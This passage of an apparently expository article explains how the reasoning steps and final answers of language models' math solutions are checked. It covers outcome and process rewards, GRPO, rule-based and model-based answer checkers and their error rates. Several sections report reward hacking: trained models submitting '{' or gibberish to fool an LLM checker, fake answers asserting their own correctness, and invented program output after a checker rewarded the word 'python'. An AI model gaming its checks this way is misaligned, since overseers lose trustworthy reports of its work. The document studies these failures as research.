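# Verifying intermediate reasoning steps in mathematical problem solving by language models

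## Answers, steps and rewards: what a reader needs to know first

Verifying intermediate reasoning steps means judging whether each step of a written solution to a mathematical problem is correct, not just the final answer. The task matters because language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) solve such problems by writing out an argument and then stating an answer. Checking the answer is usually easy, since a program can compare it with a reference answer. The argument has no such reference, and two correct arguments for the same result may have almost no lines in common, so the checker has to judge the reasoning itself.

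A *solution* is everything a model writes for a problem, including the steps and the final answer. An *intermediate step* is one unit of the solution before the final answer, usually a paragraph, a line or a single inference. An *answer checker* is a program or model that compares the final answer with the reference answer and ignores the steps. A *step verifier* is any method that judges individual steps. Correctness of a step needs a more careful definition, but for now a step is correct if it follows from the problem and from what the solver has already established.

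A *flawed-correct solution* reaches the right final answer but relies on at least one invalid step. For example, suppose a solver simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in each number. This leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the step is invalid because the 6 in 16 stands for six units and the 6 in 64 stands for six tens. Striking out the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but that answer is wrong because 13/34 is already in lowest terms and equals about 0.38.

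### How a model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given the problem and all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. In their survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) stress that training a model to predict the next token favours text that is locally plausible. Local plausibility is a weaker requirement than the validity of a whole derivation.

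The steps still help the model, because everything it writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. After writing "both numbers are divisible by 16", for example, the model can use that line when it writes the quotients. Developers therefore ask for the steps before the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model with a template that puts the reasoning in one marked section and the answer in another after it.

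Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that a model's written argument need not represent the computation inside the network. Any step verifier checks the written steps, not whether the model actually reached 1/4 that way.

### Two uses for a check

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, divide the uses of step scores into two kinds. The scores can help choose an output when the model is answering, or serve as a reward when it is learning. The same two kinds cover the uses of checks in general.

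The simplest way to guide the choice is *best-of-N selection*. Because the software draws tokens at random, a model given the same problem twice will usually write two different solutions, and one may be better. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each grade-school word problem. A second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the system returned the solution with the highest estimate. This procedure does not change the model that writes the solutions.

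In ordinary use, an answer checker doesn't help choose among 100 attempts at a problem, because anyone who has the reference answer doesn't need to choose. The verifier has to work from the problem and the text of the solution. Cobbe and colleagues did train their verifier on labels based only on final answers, but they warn that this method labels some solutions with flawed reasoning as correct. When Uesato and colleagues had no verifier to rank the samples, they chose the most common final answer, without considering the steps.

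During training, however, developers can choose problems with known answers, so they need only an answer checker to produce a score.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In an earlier and still common method, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human raters which of two replies they prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a verification function. For a mathematical problem, the function extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference answer, and gives a fixed score if the two match (10 in that project)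 and 0 if they don't.

In outline, the model writes one or more solutions to a problem in each round of training, and the answer checker marks them. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in solutions that did well, lowers it for those that did badly, and moves on to new problems. Nobody has to write out a worked solution or grade an argument, which is a large part of the appeal.

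DeepSeek-AI's version required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find it. Solutions that kept their reasoning inside the marked section earned a second reward of equal weight. This format reward depends only on the markers, so a solution with nonsense between them would also earn it. Answer checkers also make mistakes, rejecting some right answers and accepting some wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses these errors, but the rest of this introduction assumes a perfect checker.

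How far should the probability of each solution rise or fall? A score of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every attempt earns it. Algorithms therefore work with an *advantage*, the score measured against some expectation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind *Tulu 3*, trains an extra network to predict the expected score, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the extra network and uses the model's other attempts at the same problem as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

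$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The formula subtracts the group's mean reward from the solution's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are.

If rewards are 1 and 0 and a fraction $p$ of the group has the right answer, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A solution with the right answer has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and one with a wrong answer has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 solutions per problem. If eight of them are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is right, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9, and each of the other fifteen gets about −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of the method's trade-offs that advantages grow on problems the model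 nearly always solves or nearly always fails, because the standard deviation is small. A flawed-correct solution therefore has its largest advantage when it is the only one in the group to reach the right answer.

If all sixteen solutions earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the problem pushes the model in neither direction. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, as is usual, to avoid dividing zero by zero. It also uses rewards of 1 and −1 where others use 1 and 0. Apart from the effect of the small constant, this makes no difference, because shifting or stretching all the rewards in a group does not change the advantages.

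For anyone interested in steps, the detail that matters is what GRPO does with the advantage next. When the reward depends only on the answer, every token of the solution gets the same one. The line that strikes out the sixes gets exactly the push that the line "the answer is 1/4" gets. (GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, but neither device looks at whether a step is valid.)

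### Outcome reward and process reward

A reward of this kind, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, is an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* depends on the quality of the intermediate steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives definitions that amount to

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds answer } y \text{ to problem } x \text{ correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

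$$R_{\text{process}} = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $s_t$ is the score of step $t$, judged in the light of the problem and the steps up to that point. A process reward that pays only for valid steps would pay nothing for striking out digits, on 16/64 or on 13/34.

Step scores are hard to obtain. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for checking intermediate steps, so they asked human annotators to read model solutions and mark the first major mistake in each.

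### The four cases

A solution's answer can be right or wrong and its steps can be valid or invalid, which makes four combinations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, call them near ideal, lucky guess, near-miss and fully bad. A single GRPO group of four attempts at 16/64 could contain one of each:

| What the solution does | Steps | Final answer | Case | Outcome reward | Advantage |
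|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | valid | 1/4, right | near ideal | 1 | +1 |
| Strikes out both sixes | invalid | 1/4, right | lucky guess (flawed-correct) | 1 | +1 |
| Divides by 8 to get 2/8, then by 2 to get 1/4, then reports 1/8 | valid | 1/8, wrong | near-miss | 0 | −1 |
| Subtracts 16 from top and bottom | invalid | 0, wrong | fully bad | 0 | −1 |

An answer checker only checks whether a solution ends in 1/4, so it does not distinguish proper division from crossing out the sixes, or a mistake in reporting the result from a subtraction that never made sense.

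Valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so the error in a near-miss must come after the last valid step. Amjad and colleagues give an example, a word problem about two daughters planting flowers. The model sets up x + 10 = 20, finds x = 10, halves it to get 5 flowers for each daughter, and then gives 6 as the final answer. In looser usage, a near-miss may also contain a small error late in otherwise good work. *CAPO* (2025) contrasts a solution that shows an understanding of the problem but is off by one at the end with one that follows an irrelevant strategy from the start, both of which a binary reward penalises equally.

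Flawed-correct solutions also occur in less artificial problems than 16/64. Ye and colleagues give an example with four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit, and the task is to find the minimum number of weighings on a balance that will identify it. The model's solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The balance would tilt even if all the coins were genuine, with 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the tilt doesn't support the solution's deductions. The solution still ends with the correct answer, 2, and receives the full outcome reward. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model calculating how many face masks a man uses states that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gets the correct total.

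An outcome reward does not necessarily teach bad reasoning. The solver who strikes out digits earns 1 on 16/64 but 0 on 13/34, and over a large and varied set of fractions the trick would give far more wrong answers than right ones. Uesato and colleagues expect rewards for answers and rewards for steps to agree more closely in mathematics than in most other fields, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

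Usually is not always, though, and Ye and colleagues put the gap into a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model's reasoning is valid, and $\varepsilon$ the small probability that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always gets there (so the formula leaves near-misses out), the expected outcome reward is

$$\alpha + \varepsilon(1 - \alpha) = (1 - \varepsilon)\alpha + \varepsilon$$

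Training can increase this by making valid reasoning more common, which is what developers want, or by making invalid reasoning more likely to reach the correct answer. The reward alone does not distinguish the two. How often invalid reasoning succeeds by luck depends on the problems. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing already gives an $\varepsilon$ of one quarter. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards for language models, describes a more troubling route, in which a model recalls or guesses the answer and then writes a plausible justification for it.

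### Where the steps matter

A flawed-correct solution is good enough for someone who only wants to know what 16/64 comes to, but not for a teacher. A pupil who learns to strike out digits will do it again on 13/34, where it gives the wrong answer. A tutoring program that shows pupils such a solution does harm because they can't tell from the correct answer that the method is wrong. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers before a student sees them, but that wrong steps leading to right answers are much harder to catch. Work on marking students' own solutions makes a similar distinction. *MathEDU* (2025) treats deciding whether a student's answer is correct and finding the incorrect equations as separate tasks.

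Problems in research mathematics often have no final answer to check. The task is to prove a statement known from the outset, so the proof is the entire result. Mathematicians also reuse one another's lemmas and methods in new settings, where an invalid step that was harmless in the original paper may lead to a false conclusion. Similarly, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, but cancelling digits fails for most other fractions.

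Uesato and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that feedback on outcomes suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and feedback on the process suits the rest. In chip design, for example, outcomes are easier to judge than the process because engineers can measure a layout's power consumption and area, while judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. But if overseers have no independent way to confirm a system's answer, they have to rely mostly on the argument for it.

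Uesato and colleagues also worry about incentives. They imagine an assistant trained to maximise the satisfaction its users report, which could raise its score by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, the assistant may still nudge them, but their later satisfaction no longer adds to the reward for the nudge.

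## Checking the final answer with programs and computer algebra

Suppose a model has to find the probability that two fair dice give a total divisible by 3. Of the 36 equally likely throws, two give a total of 3, five give 6, four give 9 and one gives 12, so 12 throws succeed. If the model doesn't simplify the fraction, it reports 12/36. If the reference answer is 1/3, the answer checker must treat the two fractions as equal. Cai and colleagues use this pair of fractions as their example of a *false rejection*, in which a checker marks a right answer wrong. The opposite error, marking a wrong answer right, is a *false acceptance*.

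### From text to verdict

Most checkers start by extracting the answer. The model marks its final answer with `\boxed`, a command in LaTeX (the typesetting language models usually use for mathematics), and the checker extracts the contents, here `\frac{12}{36}`. A solution that ends "so the probability is one in three", with no box, may get no credit.

Next the checker normalises the text by removing differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs, a full stop after the answer, or the use of `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction than `\frac`. If the result matches the reference character for character, the checker accepts the answer and stops. Equal values written differently, such as `\frac{12}{36}` and `\frac{1}{3}`, don't match.

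The checker then parses both strings, turning each into a tree that records which operation applies to what. The tree for 12/36 is a division with 12 as the numerator and 36 as the denominator. Parsing requires some guessing because mathematical notation is ambiguous. For example, a 2 followed directly by the fraction 1/3 means seven thirds on a school worksheet but two thirds in most algebra.

With both trees in hand, the checker works out each one as a decimal and compares the decimals. Computers round, so it asks only for agreement within a tolerance $\tau$, usually a relative one:

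$$|a - b| \le \tau \cdot |b|$$

where $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ the reference. Both fractions come to 0.3333..., so 12/36 passes at any sensible tolerance. An answer of 0.33333 is less clear. It differs from 1/3 by one part in 100,000, which passes if $\tau$ is $10^{-4}$ and fails if $\tau$ is $10^{-9}$, the default in the open-source evaluator symeval. Which verdict is right depends on whether the problem wanted an exact value, and the formula has no access to the problem.

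An answer with letters in it, such as $n(n+1)/2$, has no single decimal value, so the checker uses a *computer algebra system*, software that manipulates expressions exactly. The usual choice is SymPy, a free Python library, and the AI company Hugging Face built its widely used answer checker Math-Verify on it. The system subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. In the dice example, 12/36 − 1/3 = 12/36 − 12/36 = 0, so the checker accepts the answer. A checker that runs its comparisons in sequence like this stops at the first match, so the exact comparison at the end cannot correct a wrong match made by a looser one earlier.

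A checker should accept an unreduced fraction such as 12/36 when it equals the reference answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers on 2,062 such fractions, and only Math-Verify in its default LaTeX setting accepted them. Math-Verify in a setting for plain expressions rejected every one, as did a checker that only normalises and compares strings. The fourth checker, a cascade with a numerical stage and a SymPy stage, should have accepted them, but its parser crashed on all 2,062.

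### What no algorithm can decide

SymPy simplifies by applying rewriting rules, and it can fail to reduce the difference between two equal expressions to zero. Better rules would prevent some of these failures, but not all. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that, even within a class of fairly ordinary expressions, no algorithm can decide for every expression whether it equals zero everywhere. These expressions are built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable $x$ by adding, subtracting, multiplying and nesting the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions.

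The proof hides a question about whole numbers inside a question about real ones. Since $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero exactly when $x$ is a whole number, one can take any polynomial $P$ with whole-number coefficients and write down

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n)^2 + \sin^2(\pi x_1) + \dots + \sin^2(\pi x_n)$$

Squares are never negative, so this sum is zero only where every term is zero, that is, at whole numbers that solve $P = 0$. In 1970, mathematicians settled a famous problem of David Hilbert's by proving that no algorithm can determine for every $P$ whether such whole numbers exist, so no algorithm can determine for every such sum whether it reaches zero. Richardson wrote two years before that proof, so he relied on a similar result about equations with exponentials, which is why his list includes the exponential function and ln 2. Later mathematicians proved Richardson's theorem without them.

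A checker has to decide something slightly different: whether an expression is zero *everywhere*. With more work, one can build an expression $f$ that is negative somewhere exactly when $P = 0$ has a whole-number solution. Then $|f| - f$ is zero everywhere exactly when $f$ is never negative, which means $P = 0$ has no whole-number solution. A method that could always recognise zero could therefore also solve Hilbert's problem.

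The theorem seldom matters for the answers in a typical training set. A program can always decide whether two fractions or polynomials are equal by multiplying out and collecting terms. But the theorem does rule out a checker that is right about every pair of answers, and two answers may be equal even when a simplifier fails to show that they are.

Time is a more common limit. Simplification can take a long time, so checkers limit it; Xin allowed five seconds per answer. A faster method is to substitute random numbers for the variables and see whether the two expressions agree. In *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that look for equations in data, the symbolic check took 2.55 seconds on average, while the numerical check took 0.03 seconds at 1,000 random points. The symbolic check can reject equal expressions but does not accept unequal ones, while the numerical check can accept unequal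 expressions that agree at every tested point. For example, a check that tests only positive numbers would accept $\sqrt{x^2}$ and $x$ as equal, although they differ at every negative number. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which applies numerical tests to claims in the middle of a solution, therefore treats "holds" as agreement at the tested values and not as a proof.

### Sets, intervals, units and free parameters

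Comparing answers by subtraction works only when the answers can be subtracted. The sets {1, 2} and {2, 1} are equal, but a program that reads them as lists will find different first elements. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that Math-Verify has trouble with this mismatch between lists and sets. A model may also write an interval such as (0, 2] as the inequality 0 < x ≤ 2.

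Checking is also difficult when equivalent answers use different units. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 3 hours and 180 minutes, and 0.5π and 90°. A library for dimensional analysis can do the conversion, and *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses one that treats a joule and a kg·m²/s² as interchangeable. But if the reference answer is just "3" because the question asked for hours, a person or program has to get the unit from the question before the library can convert to it.

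Subtracting one answer from another and simplifying does not always show that they are equivalent when they contain free parameters. The equation tan x = 1 has the solutions x = π/4 + kπ, where k is any integer. Another solver may write x = 5π/4 + nπ, where n is any integer. Both formulas describe the same set of numbers, since setting k = n + 1 in the first gives the second. But subtracting the first from the second leaves π + (n − k)π, which does not simplify to zero.

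Some equivalent answers fail to match because of trivial differences in notation or wording. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reference −4ni did not match the model's −4in because the letters were in a different order and one of the two had the imaginary unit in upright type. In another case, two identical infinite products failed to match because one used n as its index and the other m, and because the reference began with the words "The generating function is".

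### How often the checkers are wrong

Xin audited four checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers with rules that cannot change their value, so any rejection was certain to be false. Other rules changed the value, to test for false acceptances. This design avoids the usual difficulty of deciding who is right when a checker and a human disagree. In all, the checkers gave 307,420 verdicts across 43 kinds of rewriting.

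| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser (from the DeepSeek-Math project) | 95.2% | Rejected |
| Cascade: string, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | No verdict, because the parser failed |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Rejected, 93.0% of them over spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Rejected, 74.1% of them over spaces and punctuation |

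Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the string normaliser, the crudest of the four, ranks first partly because it wasn't scored on sets or unreduced fractions. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting handles 12/36 correctly but rejects 1/2 followed by a full stop. Real models also don't produce these rewritings in the same proportions, so the 79.9% doesn't show how many of a model's answers Math-Verify would mark correctly. The disagreement between checkers is harder to attribute to the test design. Two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs, and published reports of accuracy almost never state which setting was used.

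The cascade also had a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, and Xin tested it on wrong answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, since 10,001 differs from 10,000 by one part in 10,000. The other three checkers rejected every one. The cascade's false acceptance rate over all 1,287 such answers was 16.0%, but this average doesn't show the threshold. The tolerance does no harm in a contest where all the answers are below 1,000. But miscounting by one is a very common error in counting problems, whose answers are often large, and the cascade would accept that error whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

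Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers (programs with hand-written rules, like all those above) on answers that models wrote to problems sampled from four training collections. The language model GPT-4o labeled the answers as right or wrong, after the researchers confirmed that its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were right. But the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest collection. They also rejected a larger share of right answers when a stronger model had written them, apparently because stronger models solve the problems whose answers are awkward to write down.

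*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker were right. This is a share of the rejected responses rather than of the right answers, which makes the checker sound much worse. If 700 out of 1,000 answers are right and a checker rejects 14% of those, it rejects 98 right answers along with the 300 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the same checker's rejections are mistakes. The paper traces the false rejections mostly to ordinary words in the answer or the reference, then to formatting, then to differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

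These mistakes waste training time, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score 0. Early in their training runs, Xu and colleagues found that the checker marked all eight attempts wrong on about 50% of problems, although all eight were actually wrong on only about 35%. On the other roughly 15% of problems, the model had found a right answer but got no credit for it.

### Language models as answer checkers

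A language model can read the question, recognise that 180 minutes is 3 hours, and ignore a stray full stop. The obvious approach is to check answers with a program first and use a model only for those the program rejects. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) sends answers that SymPy cannot match to three language models and takes the majority verdict.

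Huang and colleagues used a similar hybrid to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with a small general-purpose language model as a second checker after Math-Verify. The trained model averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with Math-Verify alone. They then trained the small model specifically to check answers. On a fixed set of answers, it recognised 62% of the correct ones that Math-Verify had missed, up from 49%.

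The checker failed when it was used in reinforcement learning. After about 450 rounds, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's marks for the same solutions showed no such improvement and later fell steeply. The model in training had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or a long string of gibberish, as its answer, which the checker often accepted. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

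Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of checkers with 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. Openings that merely assert the answer is correct fooled the specially trained checker 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before its training. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but not always. Empty symbols fooled one general model with 72 billion parameters 0.4% of the time, but fooled its mathematical counterpart of the same size 18.9% of the time. The most resistant checker was xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. The main kinds of attack fooled the larger of its two versions at most 1.1% of the time, and a training run that used it showed no sign of hacking. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning is the weak point, because text in the answer can steer it.

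Rule-based checkers can be unreliable when answers are complex objects (equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions). Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which the rule-based checker Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about such answers and human annotators could determine which was right. Math-Verify was right in 5.95% of them. This is not its overall accuracy on such answers, because the sample excludes cases where both were right, but it does mean that when the two disagree, o3's verdict is almost always the one to trust.

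They then trained the same small model six times, once for each combination of three checkers and two problem collections. The answers in DeepScaleR are mostly numerical, while those in the Principia Collection are all complex objects. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Checker during training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| (before any training) | 13.31 | 13.31 |
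| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a small model trained for checking | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of checker hardly matters for numerical answers, but for complex ones it determines whether training works at all. Training with general-verifier left the model worse than it started, although this checker had agreed with the human annotators in 82.74% of the disputed cases. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the decline to the checker's errors in general. It seems likely that the model learned to game the checker, because Huang and colleagues had fooled it with up to 28.5% of their fake answers of a given kind. The 31.80 figure may slightly overstate how well GPT-OSS-120B works as a checker, because that model had also produced the reference answers in the Principia Collection, by majority vote over eight attempts,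 and was therefore comparing answers with its own.

### Correcting for a checker's errors

If developers can't get rid of the errors, they may be able to allow for them. Cai and colleagues treat the checker as a noisy channel that turns a true reward $R^*$ into an observed reward $\tilde R$. It accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_1$. Solving for the true reward gives a corrected one:

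$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, an accepted answer receives a reward of 0.9/0.7, about 1.29, and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7, about −0.14. A right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. The average reward for a wrong answer is 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values directly in the update instead.

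The formula's denominator can get small, which makes the rewards vary widely, and the formula needs $\rho_0$, which is hard to measure. A second method needs only the false rejection rate, $\rho_1$. It gives every accepted solution the weight $\rho_1$ and every rejected one the weight $\rho_1 - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. A right solution then gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the method does not directly raise or lower its probability on average. A wrong solution gets an average weight of −0.7, which lowers its probability. This raises the probability of right solutions, since the probabilities have to add up to 1.

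To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, Cai and colleagues ran a random sample of rejected answers through TinyV, a small language model that Xu and colleagues had trained to catch false rejections, and counted how many rejections it overturned. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 41.1 when trained with uncorrected rule-based rewards and 29.6 when a language model did all the marking.

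All this assumes that the checker's errors are random and occur at a constant rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) instead introduced systematic errors into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Systematic false rejections were fairly harmless. Even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, training was only slower, and one model learned to answer in Chinese.

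False acceptances did lasting damage to training. When the checker accepted any answer within a relative tolerance far looser than Xin's $10^{-4}$, the models learned to give wrong answers within it. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and progress stopped. Halving the accepted range, so that it lay on only one side of the right answer, made the outcome worse, although the checker made fewer mistakes at the start. A false acceptance rate near 1 also takes $\rho_0 + \rho_1$ to 1 or above, where the formula for the corrected reward no longer works. Using a perfect checker every tenth step got the stalled runs improving again. In a harsher case, where the checker accepted any solution containing the word "python", performance fell to almost zero, and only using a perfect checker every second step prevented this.

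### Letting the machine do the calculation

Many wrong answers come from arithmetic errors, which a computer doesn't make. In *program-aided solving*, the model writes a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The program can also be used to check a solution by comparing its output with the solution's answer.

Take a cyclist who rides to a village at 15 km/h and returns by the same road at 10 km/h. What is the average speed over the whole trip? The problem doesn't give the distance, so a program can call it d and leave it as a letter:

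```python
from sympy import symbols, simplify
d = symbols("d", positive=True)
print(simplify(2*d / (d/15 + d/10)))
```

The total distance is 2d and the total time is d/15 + d/10, or d/6. The letter cancels, and the program prints 12.

In work on language models, *symbolic execution* can mean using a computer algebra system to calculate with letters instead of numbers. The term has an older, different meaning in software testing, where a tool runs a program with letters in place of its inputs, records the condition at each branch (say, x > 100), and uses a solver to find an input that meets the condition. Testers do this to find faults in the program, such as crashes, whereas in mathematical problem solving the purpose is to calculate a number.

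Now suppose the model averages the two speeds and writes `print((15 + 10) / 2)`. The interpreter prints 12.5. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because the cyclist spends more time on the slow leg. Execution guarantees that the output follows from the program, but not that the program describes the cyclist's trip. That depends on the meaning of the English problem statement, which the interpreter isn't given.

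*Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a more elaborate system with the same gap. A language model split each problem into parts, and a SymPy-based verifier that had passed all 42 of its own tests checked them. On 20 problems, the system scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while a language model alone scored 20 every time. The system's scores depended mostly on how the model split the problems, and sound checks on the parts did not make up for a bad split. Because the model alone solved every problem, the experiment cannot show whether such checking helps on harder ones.

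Someone also has to run the program. In the collapsed runs of Egashira and colleagues, where the word "python" was enough for full marks, the model wrote tidy Python for the sum above, then invented a block labelled as output without running the code. This led it to answer −33.054, but the correct sum is 79.637.

### What a perfect answer checker would miss

Even a final-answer checker that made no errors would pass solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to check answers and not to grade the reasoning or the steps.

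In the two-dice example, one model lists the 36 throws, counts 12 whose total is a multiple of 3, and answers 1/3. Another reasons that every third whole number is a multiple of 3, so a third of all totals must be, and also answers 1/3. The checker accepts both because the answer is correct, but the second argument is flawed because the totals of two dice are not equally likely. Testing it on similar problems might not expose the flaw either, because it also gives the right probability for multiples of 2, 4 and 6. It fails for multiples of 5, where it gives 1/5 instead of 7/36.

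## What makes an intermediate step correct

The dice argument that treats all totals as equally likely ends in a true statement, that the probability is 1/3, and still contains a bad step. Saying what is bad about it means separating five properties that the word "correct" tends to run together:

- *Truth*: what the step states is the case.
- *Validity*: the step follows from what came before, by a kind of inference that never leads from true statements to a false one.
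- *Justification*: the text gives enough detail for a reader to check the inference.
- *Progress*: the step helps towards the solution.
- *Promise*: a solver who continues from this point is likely to reach the right answer.

These come apart even on 16/64.

| Line in a solution | True | Valid | Justified | Progress | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are multiples of 16, so 16/64 = 1/4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | high |
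| The sixes cancel, so 16/64 = 1/4 | yes | no | no | yes | high |
| 16/64 = 1/4 (no reason given) | yes | unclear | depends on the reader | yes | high |
| 16 is a square number | yes | yes | yes | no | high |
| 16/64 = 2/6 (an earlier slip), so 16/64 = 1/3 | no | yes | yes | no | low |

Striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, but the method is invalid, since striking out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A line-by-line algebra check can't detect the invalid move in 16/64 because it tests only whether the two fractions are equal and doesn't receive the explanation "the sixes cancel."

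The line "16/64 = 1/4" on its own contains no inference to judge. In formal logic, a mathematical truth follows from any premises, so a solution that stated only the problem and the right answer would pass a test of logical consequence alone. Markers therefore have to judge the inference given in the text. How much a solution has to show depends on the reader. It may need to include the division by 16 for a ten-year-old, but not for a mathematician.

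Promise differs from the other criteria because it depends on the solver that continues from the step. A *Monte Carlo label* measures promise by having a model write several continuations from a step and counting how many reach the right answer. After the sixes are cancelled, nearly every continuation will end in 1/4, so the invalid step gets a very high label. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two different models label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The models agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreed less often in longer solutions. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that models trained to score steps learn whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether it is right in any absolute sense.

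Some definitions deliberately combine validity and promise. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts Uesato and colleagues' notion of a "significant error", a step where the reasoning is incorrect (validity) or that makes the solution unreachable unless the step is revised (promise).

### An equation that gains a solution

Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x + 6 = x², or x² − x − 6 = 0, which factorises as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0. So x = 3 or x = −2. Putting 3 back into the original equation gives √9 = 3, which is true, but putting −2 back gives √4 = −2, which is false because √4 means the positive root, 2.

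Squaring introduces the extra root. Equal numbers have equal squares, but two numbers with equal squares may also be opposites. The squared equation therefore also holds for solutions of √(x + 6) = −x, and −2 is one. Every line of the working is valid, but together the lines prove only that any solution must be 3 or −2, not that either number is a solution.

A solver who reports the larger root without checking either one gets the right answer, 3, by luck. On √(x + 6) = −x, the same method gives 3 again, but the right answer is −2. On √(3x − 2) = x, the roots 1 and 2 are both solutions, and the method misses 1.

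Can computer algebra tell this solver from a careful one? SymPy can solve each line and compare the solution sets. The original equation has the set {3}, the squared equation has {−2, 3}, and the final line, x = 3, has {3}. There are three natural ways to use these sets:

- If every line must have the same set as the line before, the checker rejects the squaring, which is a perfectly good move.
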